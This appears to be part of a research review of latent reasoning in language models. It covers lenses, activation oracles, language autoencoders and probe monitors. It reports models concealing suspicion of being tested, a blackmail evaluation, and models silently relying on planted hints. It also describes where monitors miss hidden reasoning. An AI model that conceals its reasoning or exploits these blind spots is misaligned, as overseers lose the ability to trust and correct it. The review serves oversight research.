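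When the program could also take numbers from the question, it found a complete solution for 65 to 93 percent of the correct answers, depending on the model. As a control, it searched the same vectors for five solutions to other problems, and it found even the most common of these only 2 to 8 percent of the time. So searching ten words per vector isn't enough to find just any solution.

The 93 percent came from Coconut on GPT-2, whose vectors often show the inputs to a calculation as well as the result. In a problem requiring 10 × 3 = 30, the first vector had 3 and 10 among its top words and the second had 30. The other three models mostly show only results. Without numbers from the question, the program found complete solutions for 65 percent of Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2, but for only 8 to 17 percent of the other models' correct answers.

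Longer solutions were harder to find. The rate of finding them fell from 99 percent on two-step problems to 38 percent on five-step problems for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85 to 20 percent for CODI on GPT-2. Some failures were due to the method. In one case the model added three numbers at once, while the known solution added them in pairs. In another it represented 30 percent as "30", while the solution had 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on how interpretable these models are. The figures could also be too high, because finding all the right numbers in the right order doesn't prove that the model combined them in that way.

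When the model answered wrongly, the program found a correct solution only 24 to 36 percent of the time, and an incorrect solution was more prominent in the vectors. In one problem, Coconut had to work out how much money Bailey started with, given that she received 5 dollars a week for 8 weeks and ended up with 100 dollars. It answered 140. Its vectors showed 40 and then 140, so it had apparently added the 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The correct answer, 60, ranked lower. Here the latent steps were as useful to an observer as a written solution, because they showed where the mistake was.

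### Reconstructing a solution nobody has supplied

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, doesn't require a correct solution to search for, which an overseer usually won't have. It assumes that the highest-ranked number at each latent position is the result of a calculation, then lists the sums, differences, products and quotients that could have produced it from numbers in the question or in earlier vectors. To choose between these formulas, it changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes as the formula predicts.

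In the medals problem, the first vector had no number among its top ten words. The highest-ranked number was 39 at the second vector, 17 at the third and 39 again at the fifth. Either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10 could explain the 17. The table gives the top word at each position after three changes to the question.

| Latent vector | Ali has 23 medals | Izzy has 6 fewer | The judges awarded 20 times as many |
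|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | ( | ( |
| 2 | 41 | 40 | 39 |
| 3 | 18 | >> (then 16) | 17 |
| 4 | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) |
| 5 | 41 | 40 | 39 |
| 6 | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| 7 | S | dra | atching |
| Answer | 410 | 400 | 780 |

The formula 5 + 22 − 10 predicts 18, 18 and 7 for the third vector. The observed values were 18, 16 and 17, so this formula passed only the first check. The formula 22 − 5 predicts all three values correctly. The method also confirmed 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth vector in three of three checks, and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer in two of three. It recovered the standard solution without having access to it.

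The table also suggests that the model doesn't follow this solution in order. The 39 appears at the second vector, before the 17 it is supposed to depend on. When Izzy has 6 fewer medals, the total should be 22 + 16 = 38, but the model had 40 at both the second and fifth vectors and answered 400. The wrong total appeared before the correct 16, so in that run the model probably didn't get its total by adding 22 to the number in the third vector. Changing the question can alter every vector, so these checks show that a number follows a formula but not which vector it came from. To find that out, a researcher would have to patch the third vector and see whether the fifth changes.

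Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the method to 460 problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, it recovered a full solution for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, 84 percent when it had to pass two, and 67 percent when it had to pass all three. The 67 percent figure is the most informative because the wrong formula for the medals problem also passed one check.

Coconut's rates on GPT-2 were up to 62 percentage points lower when the answer was wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model may skip steps in those cases and make mistakes as a result. Long problems may also explain part of the gap, since models probably make more mistakes on them and the first search found fewer of their solutions. Whatever the cause, an overseer could treat a failure to reconstruct the steps as a warning that the answer is less likely to be right.

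### Reading Huginn through its loops

Huginn poses a different problem for these tools, because the state that leaves its loop passes through two more layers, the coda, before it reaches the output layer. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* therefore compares the ordinary logit lens with a "coda lens" that includes them:

logit lens: softmax(W · Norm(s))
coda lens: softmax(W · Norm(C(Norm(s))))

Here s is the state after any layer and C is the coda. The test problems were sums such as (9 + 8) × 2, with 16 passes and instructions to give only the answer. These are the top five words for one problem on the last pass:

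| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the first looped layer | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After the fourth looped layer | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The logit lens and the coda lens give different results when applied to the same vectors in Huginn. With the logit lens, the first three looped layers seem to be doing arithmetic and the fourth seems to produce nonsense. With the coda lens, nearly all the top words at the fourth layer are numbers, but almost none are at the first two. A researcher who used only one lens, or looked at only one layer, could conclude either that Huginn was calculating or that it wasn't.

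Only the fourth layer sends its output both to the first layer, for the next pass, and to the coda. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* suggests this may explain its unusual form. The difference doesn't disappear with more passes. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that in many looped models each layer settles into its own stable state. The model keeps cycling through these states, so neighbouring layers can need different lenses however many passes it runs.

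The best-founded reading uses the coda lens after the fourth layer, at the end of each pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model normally produces its output from this same place in the network. The reading therefore gives the word that Huginn would have chosen if it had stopped there. Using the coda lens after the first layer gives the coda an input that it never receives in normal use.

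Olszowiec and colleagues used this reading to find the pass after which the top word never changes. For Huginn, 33 percent of the words in its answers were final after one pass, and 90 percent were final only after 8 to 11 of the 16 passes. For most of the other looped models they studied, 76 to 89 percent were final after the first pass. On arithmetic, Huginn's top word changed more often as the numbers grew longer, from 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 times with three-digit numbers. In one example from a student project by von Busch (2026), *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, Huginn was adding 732 and 359, and its choice for the third digit of the answer changed from a wrong 0 to a correct 9 between passes 22 and 23.

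These results show Huginn revising its answer, but a model can do that without working through intermediate steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looked for such steps directly. To solve 2 × 3 + 1 in stages, Huginn would have to find 6 before 7, so the rank of "6" should improve before the rank of "7". On 67 problems that Huginn solved correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer improved in rank together over the first few passes, with the final answer ranked higher. At around the sixth pass, the intermediate result moved above the final answer in most examples. The paper mentions that the model might be revising its answer in light of the intermediate result, but leaves this to later work.

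This is weaker evidence against latent reasoning than it may seem, because no lens can find intermediate results that a model doesn't compute. Huginn solved only 19 percent of these simple sums when it had to answer straight away, and never more than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems, even with 256 passes. The paper suggests patching as a next step.

### A lens with a range of two passes

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tried a tool that takes later layers into account. They measured how a small change in a state h affects a later target state, averaged this over many texts to get a matrix J, and used J to translate the state before applying the output layer:

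J = average of ∂h_target / ∂h
reading = W · J h

In Huginn, each such lens worked only for states within about two passes of its target. A lens aimed at the last of 16 passes couldn't read the first ten or so, whatever they contained. When Wang and Reid fitted a lens for the end of every pass, the same concepts were about equally readable throughout. Their earlier test used only a few targets, and the uneven distances between states and targets had made concepts seem to build up from pass to pass.

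When a prompt asked Huginn for the capital of the country famous for sushi, suitable lenses recovered "Tokyo" from the second or third pass until the end. To test whether Huginn had stored the answer, researchers replaced the question partway through a run with one that differed by a single word. They could do this because Huginn receives the question again on every pass. Huginn switched to the new question's answer in all 30 tests, even when the change came as late as pass 12, and the old answer faded within about two passes. Huginn was therefore working out the answer repeatedly, so a word can stay readable for 16 passes without being stored.

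Wang and Reid also recovered an intermediate idea outside arithmetic. They asked which currency people used in the boot-shaped country before 2002. The looped model Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. Over Ouro's four loops, "Italy" became increasingly prominent in its states, while the wrong answer, "euro", peaked in the second loop and then declined. Huginn answered the euro, and "Italy" was almost absent from its states. Here, the model had probably failed to take the intermediate step, rather than the lens failing to detect it.

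### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments used models with between 124 million and 3.5 billion parameters, and the results show no clear trend with size. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could reconstruct CODI's solutions about as often on Llama 3.2 1B as on the much smaller GPT-2, but their rate for Coconut was up to 49 percentage points lower on Llama. Chang and colleagues, who tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, report that the lens's top word matched the corresponding written step 38 percent of the time, which is far better than chance but would give an incomplete transcript.

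Arithmetic also suits these tools unusually well, because a small whole number is usually a single token and anyone can check whether it is right. Even so, only 460 of the 1,319 problems in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test set qualified for forward chaining, which requires every number to be a single token and to occur only once. The method also relies on having only a few operations to try. Reasoning about what a user wants or how to phrase a refusal has no short list of formulas, and a researcher may not know which words to expect.

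Training may matter more than model size or subject. Coconut and CODI both train models on written solutions, which favors vectors that stay close to the words they replace. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this training may explain their encouraging results, and that the logit lens may fail on models with weaker ties to language.

Huginn's training also pushes its states towards words, although the model never had to replace written steps with latent ones. The number of passes varied at random, so the same output layer had to produce text from states at many depths. Wang and Reid think this is why the plain logit lens found the word Huginn wrote next at 15 to 25 percent of positions throughout the loop. In the middle layers of an ordinary Qwen model, it found the next word at no more than 9 percent of positions. A model that learned to use latent steps purely from rewards for correct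 answers would be under much less pressure to keep its states close to words, and none of these studies examined one.

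## Can hidden states be translated into words?

Hidden states can be partly translated into words. Since late 2025, researchers have built tools that answer questions about a hidden state, describe it in full sentences, or list the words it makes a model more likely to produce. These tools have recovered information that never appeared in the models' output. They also produce plausible but false statements, and researchers have barely tested them on models that reason in latent space.

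### Putting questions to a hidden state

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, such as "Is this statement true?" or "What is the assistant's tone?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it was to examine. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the states come from, a placeholder for each state, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the examined state v to the oracle's own state h at the placeholder:

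h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length, so v always enters with the same length as h, whichever layer it came from.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the examined model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle receives the states from up to 20 tokens of text and has to write the tokens that came just before or after them. Any collection of text can supply an unlimited number of these last examples.

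Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested oracles on models that had secrets. In a guessing game, twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about one word, such as "moon", but never said it. The researchers gave an oracle hidden states from a conversation that didn't contain the word, then asked what the word was. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads hidden states. With Llama 3.3 70B models that secretly followed an encoded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. For one of the three kinds of secret, reading hidden states worked less well than having the model complete a sentence like "The secret is" as if the user were writing it.

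An oracle can answer correctly without reading the answer from the hidden state. Hidden states hold much of the text that produced them, so an oracle could reconstruct that text and infer a plausible answer from it, which researchers call text inversion. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then took hidden states from prompts that gave only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". When asked for that person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for three open-weight models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for copies without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, was right 35 percent of the time.

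These answers can't have come from the text. But the open-weight models themselves could answer such questions more than 80 percent of the time, so the oracles recovered only a small part of the information stored in the models. The rest may not have been in the hidden states, since a model may retrieve a person's favourite food only when someone asks about it.

An oracle's weights also contain most of the knowledge in the model it examines. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes experiments on facts that the Chinese model Qwen censors. The oracle was a retrained Qwen, so its weights already contained those facts, and it answered more readily when it received no hidden states. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the oracle read the fact from the hidden states, unless the researcher has also run the oracle without them.

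Progress on these problems has been slow. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists text inversion among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate. It proposes improving the training conversations and using states from several layers at once, but a post about the same work, *Building better activation oracles*, calls the gains in capability marginal. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty because they weren't trained to.

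### Describing a state well enough to rebuild it

A question can suggest its own answer. A researcher who asks an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian may get a "yes" that has more to do with the question than with the state. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by describing a state without being asked anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks together, both made from the model they want to examine:

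1. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h, and the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error.

They report how well this works as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

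E stands for an average over many states, and h̄ is the average state. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The two networks could develop their own code, and in some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" as it read a text. This keeps the descriptions in English, but the verbalizer also learns what a description of machine thought looks like from what another model imagined. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

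To test whether the descriptions nevertheless contained a code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They then used the reconstructor to turn the old and new descriptions into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's real state. About half the time, the model then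 rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

This edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids that problem. A prompt asked for an odd number, but the instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the hidden state and adjusted the state to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no numbers for the model to repeat, so it probably changed how the model understood the situation.

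Many details in the descriptions are false. For example, given a text on Korean history, the verbalizer named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was not reliable enough to show whether a single claim was true.

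All these figures concern claims about the text, which can be checked against the text itself. Claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked this way, so *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false. If the verbalizer mentions dogs when the model is reading a baking recipe, the model was probably not computing anything about dogs, but nobody can rule it out. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines several independent descriptions of the same text and has a judge list every distinct claim, including those that conflict. Agreement between descriptions makes a random error less likely, but it can't reveal a bias they all share.

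Fraser-Taliente and colleagues approached the problem indirectly by looking for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description showed this suspicion. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. As expected, more realistic prompts generally lowered the rate of flagged responses, and pushing the model's states towards "this is a test" raised it.

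That is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something real. But in one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own writing. The descriptions didn't mention it even next to the words in which the model stated it. So an overseer can't conclude from a harmless description that the model had no such thought.

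### Reading the words a state is disposed to produce

Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, on looped models. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July 2026 and summarized in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The J-lens uses the averaged matrix J from the previous section instead of a trained translator. Gurnee and colleagues calculate one J for each layer from 1,000 texts, and the target is the model's final-layer state at the same position and every later one. The logit lens leaves out J and so assumes that every layer represents words in the same way. Averaging over many texts removes effects that depend on one context, and the J-lens then gives a list of words that the state would tend to make the model say if the occasion arose.

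Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on questions with an unstated step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions, these swaps produced the predicted new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

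Exchanging the unstated step ("spider") took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer ("8"), by a median of about 17 percent, so the model was using "spider" before it had "8". If the direction for "spider" had already contained a little of "8", and the exchange had only swapped one answer for another, both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

The lens can also reveal a computation unrelated to the text the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in one layer and "seven" in a later one.

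Only a small part of a hidden state seems to be needed for such reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the states that can be built by combining a few lens words, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the hidden states at any layer. They split vectors that represented an unstated step, such as a country, into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed 61 percent of answers as predicted, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. The second figure fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

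This makes the autoencoders' scores harder to interpret. A description could account for 80 percent of a state's variance and still leave out the small part that determines the answer.

A computation can also affect a model's behaviour without going through anything the J-lens can read. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it used information about the width to break the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how wide the lines were, the model again used this information and gave the width, and this time numbers appeared in the lens. In another test, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model worked with a Spanish passage. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

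The lens shows a list of single tokens, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, appears as two unconnected words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to whole phrases and tests it by swapping in a different state and checking whether the phrase ranking changes accordingly. A list of phrases still doesn't show how they fit together. If the lens shows "user", "deceive" and "refuse", the model may be planning to deceive the user or may be refusing to do so.

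### Trying the methods on latent steps

An oracle for continuous thoughts would need correct answers to train on. With ordinary text, researchers can supply them because they know what the model was reading. But nobody knows in advance what a continuous thought means, which is what the oracle is supposed to find out.

iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describes an attempt to get around this with a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. The oracle learned to predict the final answer from a latent step, to reconstruct the question, and to estimate how much the answer would change if the step were missing. The resulting interpretations were "mostly coherent but wrong". Asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle replied that it was thinking "72", which was the final answer. This was a small, informal project, and its author blames the training tasks, all of which involved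 the final answer. But the oracle's mistake resembles text inversion, because it had learned to say what would come out at the end rather than what the step contributed.

Autoencoders don't need labelled answers, so they might suit latent steps better, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no tests on models like Coconut or Huginn. The autoencoders' starting summaries would also have to change, because a continuous thought has no text of its own to summarize. The second network that SIM-CoT uses in training also translates latent thoughts, although its output was uninformative on question answering.

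The J-lens has been tested the most thoroughly. When Wang and Reid aimed it at the end of the last of Ouro's four loops, it showed only punctuation for the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop recovered meaningful words from the second loop on. Ouro's training makes the output layer predict text after every loop, so each loop ends in a state close to words, which the next loop converts into a different form. The lens aimed at the last loop couldn't track the information through that conversion. A reading without meaningful words can therefore result from a badly aimed lens as well as from an empty state.

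Developers could also design the latent steps to be readable. In *J-CoT* (2026), a model passes a set of weights on vocabulary words from one cycle to the next instead of a full hidden state. Anyone with a log of these weights could see which words the model carried forward and how strongly. But within each cycle, ordinary layers process the weights using the full hidden state, so the log wouldn't show how the model got from one set to the next.

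### One thought, several paths

A translation may also fail because a continuous thought doesn't correspond to any one step of written reasoning. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that such thoughts are possible when a model searches a network of one-way links. In the version of this task in *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), the prompt lists the links, then gives a starting point and two possible destinations, and the model has to pick the destination that can be reached from the starting point.

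Suppose one-way streets lead from A to B and C, from B to D, from C to E, from D to F, and from E to G. A separate street leads from H to I. Can a driver who starts at A reach G or I? A written search follows one street at a time, while each continuous thought can follow all the streets that lead on from the places reached so far:

| Step | Places in the continuous thought | Street in the written search |
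|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A → B |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | B → D |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | D → F, a dead end |
| 4 | | A → C |
| 5 | | C → E |
| 6 | | E → G |

If u_A is the vector for A and so on, and every place has equal weight, the second thought is:

t₂ = (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E) / √5

The model compares the third thought with the vectors for G and I. The thought contains G but not I, so the model answers G.

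The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can solve every problem of this kind, up to a fixed number of places. It needs as many thoughts as the network's diameter, which is the number of links in the longest of the shortest routes between places. For n places, the best known general result for written reasoning in a transformer of fixed depth requires a number of steps that grows with n². With 100 places and a diameter of 10, that means 10 thoughts, compared with a number of written steps on the order of 10,000. A written search can be faster, and with a lucky first choice the one in the example would have gone straight from A to C, E and G in three steps.

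A correct and complete translation of t₂ is "A driver from A can reach A, B, C, D and E within two streets". "The driver is at D" would be wrong, and so would "The driver is at D or E", because t₂ doesn't represent uncertainty between two places. So a thought in superposition can't be translated into one step of a written search, but it can be translated into a list.

A fluent verbalizer might instead add information that isn't in the thought. The third thought contains G but not the streets that lead there. If a verbalizer described it as "The driver goes from A through C and E to G", the route would be correct, but the verbalizer would have worked it out from the question rather than found it in the thought. Anyone who checked the route on the map would still count the description as accurate.

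Even the list can be recovered only if the places have clearly separate directions. In the proof, the number of dimensions can grow with the vocabulary, so each place can have its own direction. Real models have far more words than dimensions, so some directions must be combinations of others. For example, with two dimensions, B might be (1, 0), C (0, 1) and D (1, 1). The state (1, 1) could then mean either "B and C" or "D".

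Gurnee and colleagues face the same ambiguity because their lens has one direction for every token, and many combinations of directions add up to the same state. They choose a combination with few words, which gives D in this example. That is usually a sensible guess, but it would be wrong if the search had reached B and C.

The proof shows what a transformer can do with suitable weights, not what trained models do. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of superposition only in models trained with latent thoughts from the start.

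### When several explanations pass the same tests

Explanations of what a neural network does from one step to the next can also be ambiguous. Even when researchers can read and change every hidden state, more than one explanation often fits the available evidence.

Suppose a network multiplies two numbers and adds one, as in 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, and a middle layer stores the 4 and the 5 but not yet their product. A researcher who thinks the network has already multiplied them trains a powerful translator to read the product from that layer. The translator outputs 20, but only because it does the multiplication itself.

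An intervention does not reveal the mistake either. To change the supposed product from 20 to 24, the researcher uses the translator to find a state that it reads as 24. That state actually stores 4 and 6, so the network answers 25, as the explanation predicted. The false explanation has now passed tests of both reading and intervention. With a sufficiently flexible translator, a researcher could pass off many different procedures as the one the network follows.

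Limiting the translator's complexity helps. A linear probe is too simple to multiply the 4 by the 5, but that simplicity also makes it miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list the ability to read such information as a possible advantage of their autoencoders over probes, but they also worry that the verbalizer could draw conclusions that the hidden state doesn't contain. Both effects come from the same flexibility, so it is hard to keep one and remove the other.

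Some explanations are still better than others. If the middle layer held only the product, the network would be in the same state there for 4 × 5 as for 2 × 10. It isn't, so the researcher can reject that explanation. In the previous section's medals problem, two formulas produced the 17, but only one predicted the new results when the numbers in the question were changed. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of when each exchange took effect worked the same way. Each test used a situation in which the rival explanations made different predictions.

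Some predictions can be checked outside the network. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began to answer, and in one case before the message contained any obvious clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Descriptions that were plausible but made up would have been unlikely to lead them to this data.

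Tests like these can show that one explanation is better than another, but not that it is the only one possible. That is often enough for an overseer who wants to predict when a model will mislead a user, because two explanations that always give the same predictions are equally useful for that purpose. The danger is that two explanations may give the same predictions in every case tested so far but different ones in a later case that matters. Researchers can also compare only the explanations someone has thought of.

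### Not yet understood, or not understandable?

A state may have a translation even when a tool fails to find it. States from Ouro's first three loops seemed to translate into punctuation, but the same states translated into meaningful words when Wang and Reid changed the target of the lens. A failure shows at most that people don't yet understand a state. To show that a state can't be understood, someone would have to rule out tools that nobody has built.

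Anyone with access to a hidden state can describe it completely by writing out its numbers. The useful question is whether a person could predict what the state will do from a description short enough to follow. Length alone may be less of an obstacle than it seems. With a vocabulary the size of Llama 3.2 1B's, a 500-token description can convey at most about 8,500 bits, roughly a quarter of the upper limit for one of the model's hidden states. Readable English conveys far less than its maximum, but the hidden state probably also holds far less than its own.

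The autoencoders fail to explain 20 to 40 percent of a state's variance, and it is unclear what this unexplained part contains. It could be noise, details that would take more words to describe, or something the verbalizer cannot express. Researchers could test whether it is details by allowing longer descriptions and seeing whether the unexplained part shrinks. They could also remove the unexplained part from the model's states as it runs. If the model's behaviour didn't change, that part would probably be noise, at least for the tasks they tried.

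Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the third possibility seriously. A model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) may be unable to name the trigger, and a verbalizer made from a copy of that model could have the same limitation. Yet other tools can sometimes detect the trigger. Similarly, the J-lens showed nothing when a model was using the length of a line of text, but other interpretability research has found how models represent that length. People may therefore be able to understand by other means what a model or its copy can't put into words.

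If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, programs can have properties that no efficient inspection could find. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces such properties.

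## Can a monitor detect misbehaviour without a written trace?

In small experiments, monitors that read hidden states have detected misbehaviour in models that reason in latent space, in some cases about as well as in models that write out their reasoning. The monitors did not translate the latent steps, and some may not have used them at all, so the results may not extend to a model whose misbehaviour shows up only in those steps.

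### Looking for one property

The tools in the last two sections are meant to recover what a hidden state contains. Monitoring is easier because a monitor only has to determine one thing chosen in advance, such as whether the model copied its answer from the user. In the medals problem, it could do this without finding the 17 or the 39.

A monitor that reads hidden states is usually a probe. The model has already computed the states, so a probe needs little extra computation and can score every token while the model is still writing (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Google runs probes in public versions of Gemini to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their best probes matched a classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of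 the cost.

Those probes examine the user's request, which is already in plain text. Detecting something about the model's own behaviour that its text doesn't reveal is harder, but it can also work, at least in models that write out their reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. They looked at cases where the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. The hint had changed the model's answer in some of these cases, while in others the model would have chosen the same answer anyway.

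Probes that read the hidden states at the end of the reasoning told the two apart better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did from the full text. Probes that read the states before the first word of reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, so the states contained usable evidence before the model had written anything. A stronger reader might have found more evidence in the text.

### How to score a monitor

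Most of these experiments score monitors by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Ties count as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the monitor's score for a guilty case and S⁻ its score for an innocent one. Suppose a monitor gives three guilty cases 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two innocent cases 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each guilty case with each innocent one gives six pairs. The guilty case scores higher in five of them, all but 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

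### A planted answer

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared written and latent reasoning directly by adding a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The hint stands in for any cue that a model might exploit without saying so, such as an accidentally leaked answer.

They ran each model with and without the hint, always taking the most likely word, and defined reliance by comparing the two answers:

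Y = 1 if answer with hint ≠ answer without hint, and answer with hint = hinted answer
Y = 0 otherwise

The monitor sees only the run with the hint and has to predict Y. The hinted answer is always correct, so the monitor has to judge whether the model would have got it right unaided. A wrong hint would make the task easier. A model would rarely arrive at a particular wrong answer by itself, so the monitor could detect reliance just by checking whether the model repeated the hint.

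Ferreira and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B in four ways: to answer immediately, to write its reasoning first, to use six latent steps with CODI, and to use six latent steps with SIM-CoT. They used GSM8K for mathematics and ECQA for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly without a hint.

| Training | Mathematics | Question answering |
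|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| Written reasoning | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| CODI | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1 | 64.4 |

In mathematics, latent steps improved the model's performance more than four fifths as much as written reasoning did. In question answering, the model did best without either kind of reasoning.

At first, some models made poor use of the hint. CODI's accuracy in mathematics fell from 55.5 to 30.7 percent when the question included the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models further on questions with and without hints, and saved versions that relied on hints to different degrees. By the end, every model answered more than 93 percent of hinted questions correctly, and none had lost more than 2.4 percentage points on questions without hints.

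They compared several monitors:

- An exact-match rule flags every answer that equals the hint.
- A prompted language model, Qwen3 14B, reads the written reasoning and judges whether the hint steered it.
- A language model trained on labelled examples reads the question, the hint and the answer, together with any written reasoning. For latent models, it can also read the words that the logit lens or SIM-CoT's second network recovers from the latent steps.
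- A probe reads the hidden states at the answer itself, in six of the model's layers.

### When the working contradicts the answer

In mathematics, written reasoning often revealed that a model had relied on a hint. One model wrote that 20 − 4 = 16 and that 16/20 × 100 = 80, then answered 60, the number in the hint. When a model had relied on the hint, its answer contradicted the last step of its working 79 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent when it hadn't. A monitor that could read the working therefore did better than one given only the answer.

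Such contradictions were much rarer in question answering, where the written reasoning gave the monitor no advantage. Ferreira and colleagues counted a mismatch when the reasoning never mentioned the option the model chose, as when a model wrote that people use comforters in the bedroom and then picked the living room. This happened in 26 percent of cases where the model relied on the user's suggestion and 7 percent where it did not. Several options can seem plausible for an everyday question, so a model can write sensible support for whichever one the user suggested.

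To check that mismatches were what mattered, the researchers replaced the reasoning in every case of reliance with reasoning from another question. This raised the text monitor's AUROC on question answering from 0.68 to 0.82.

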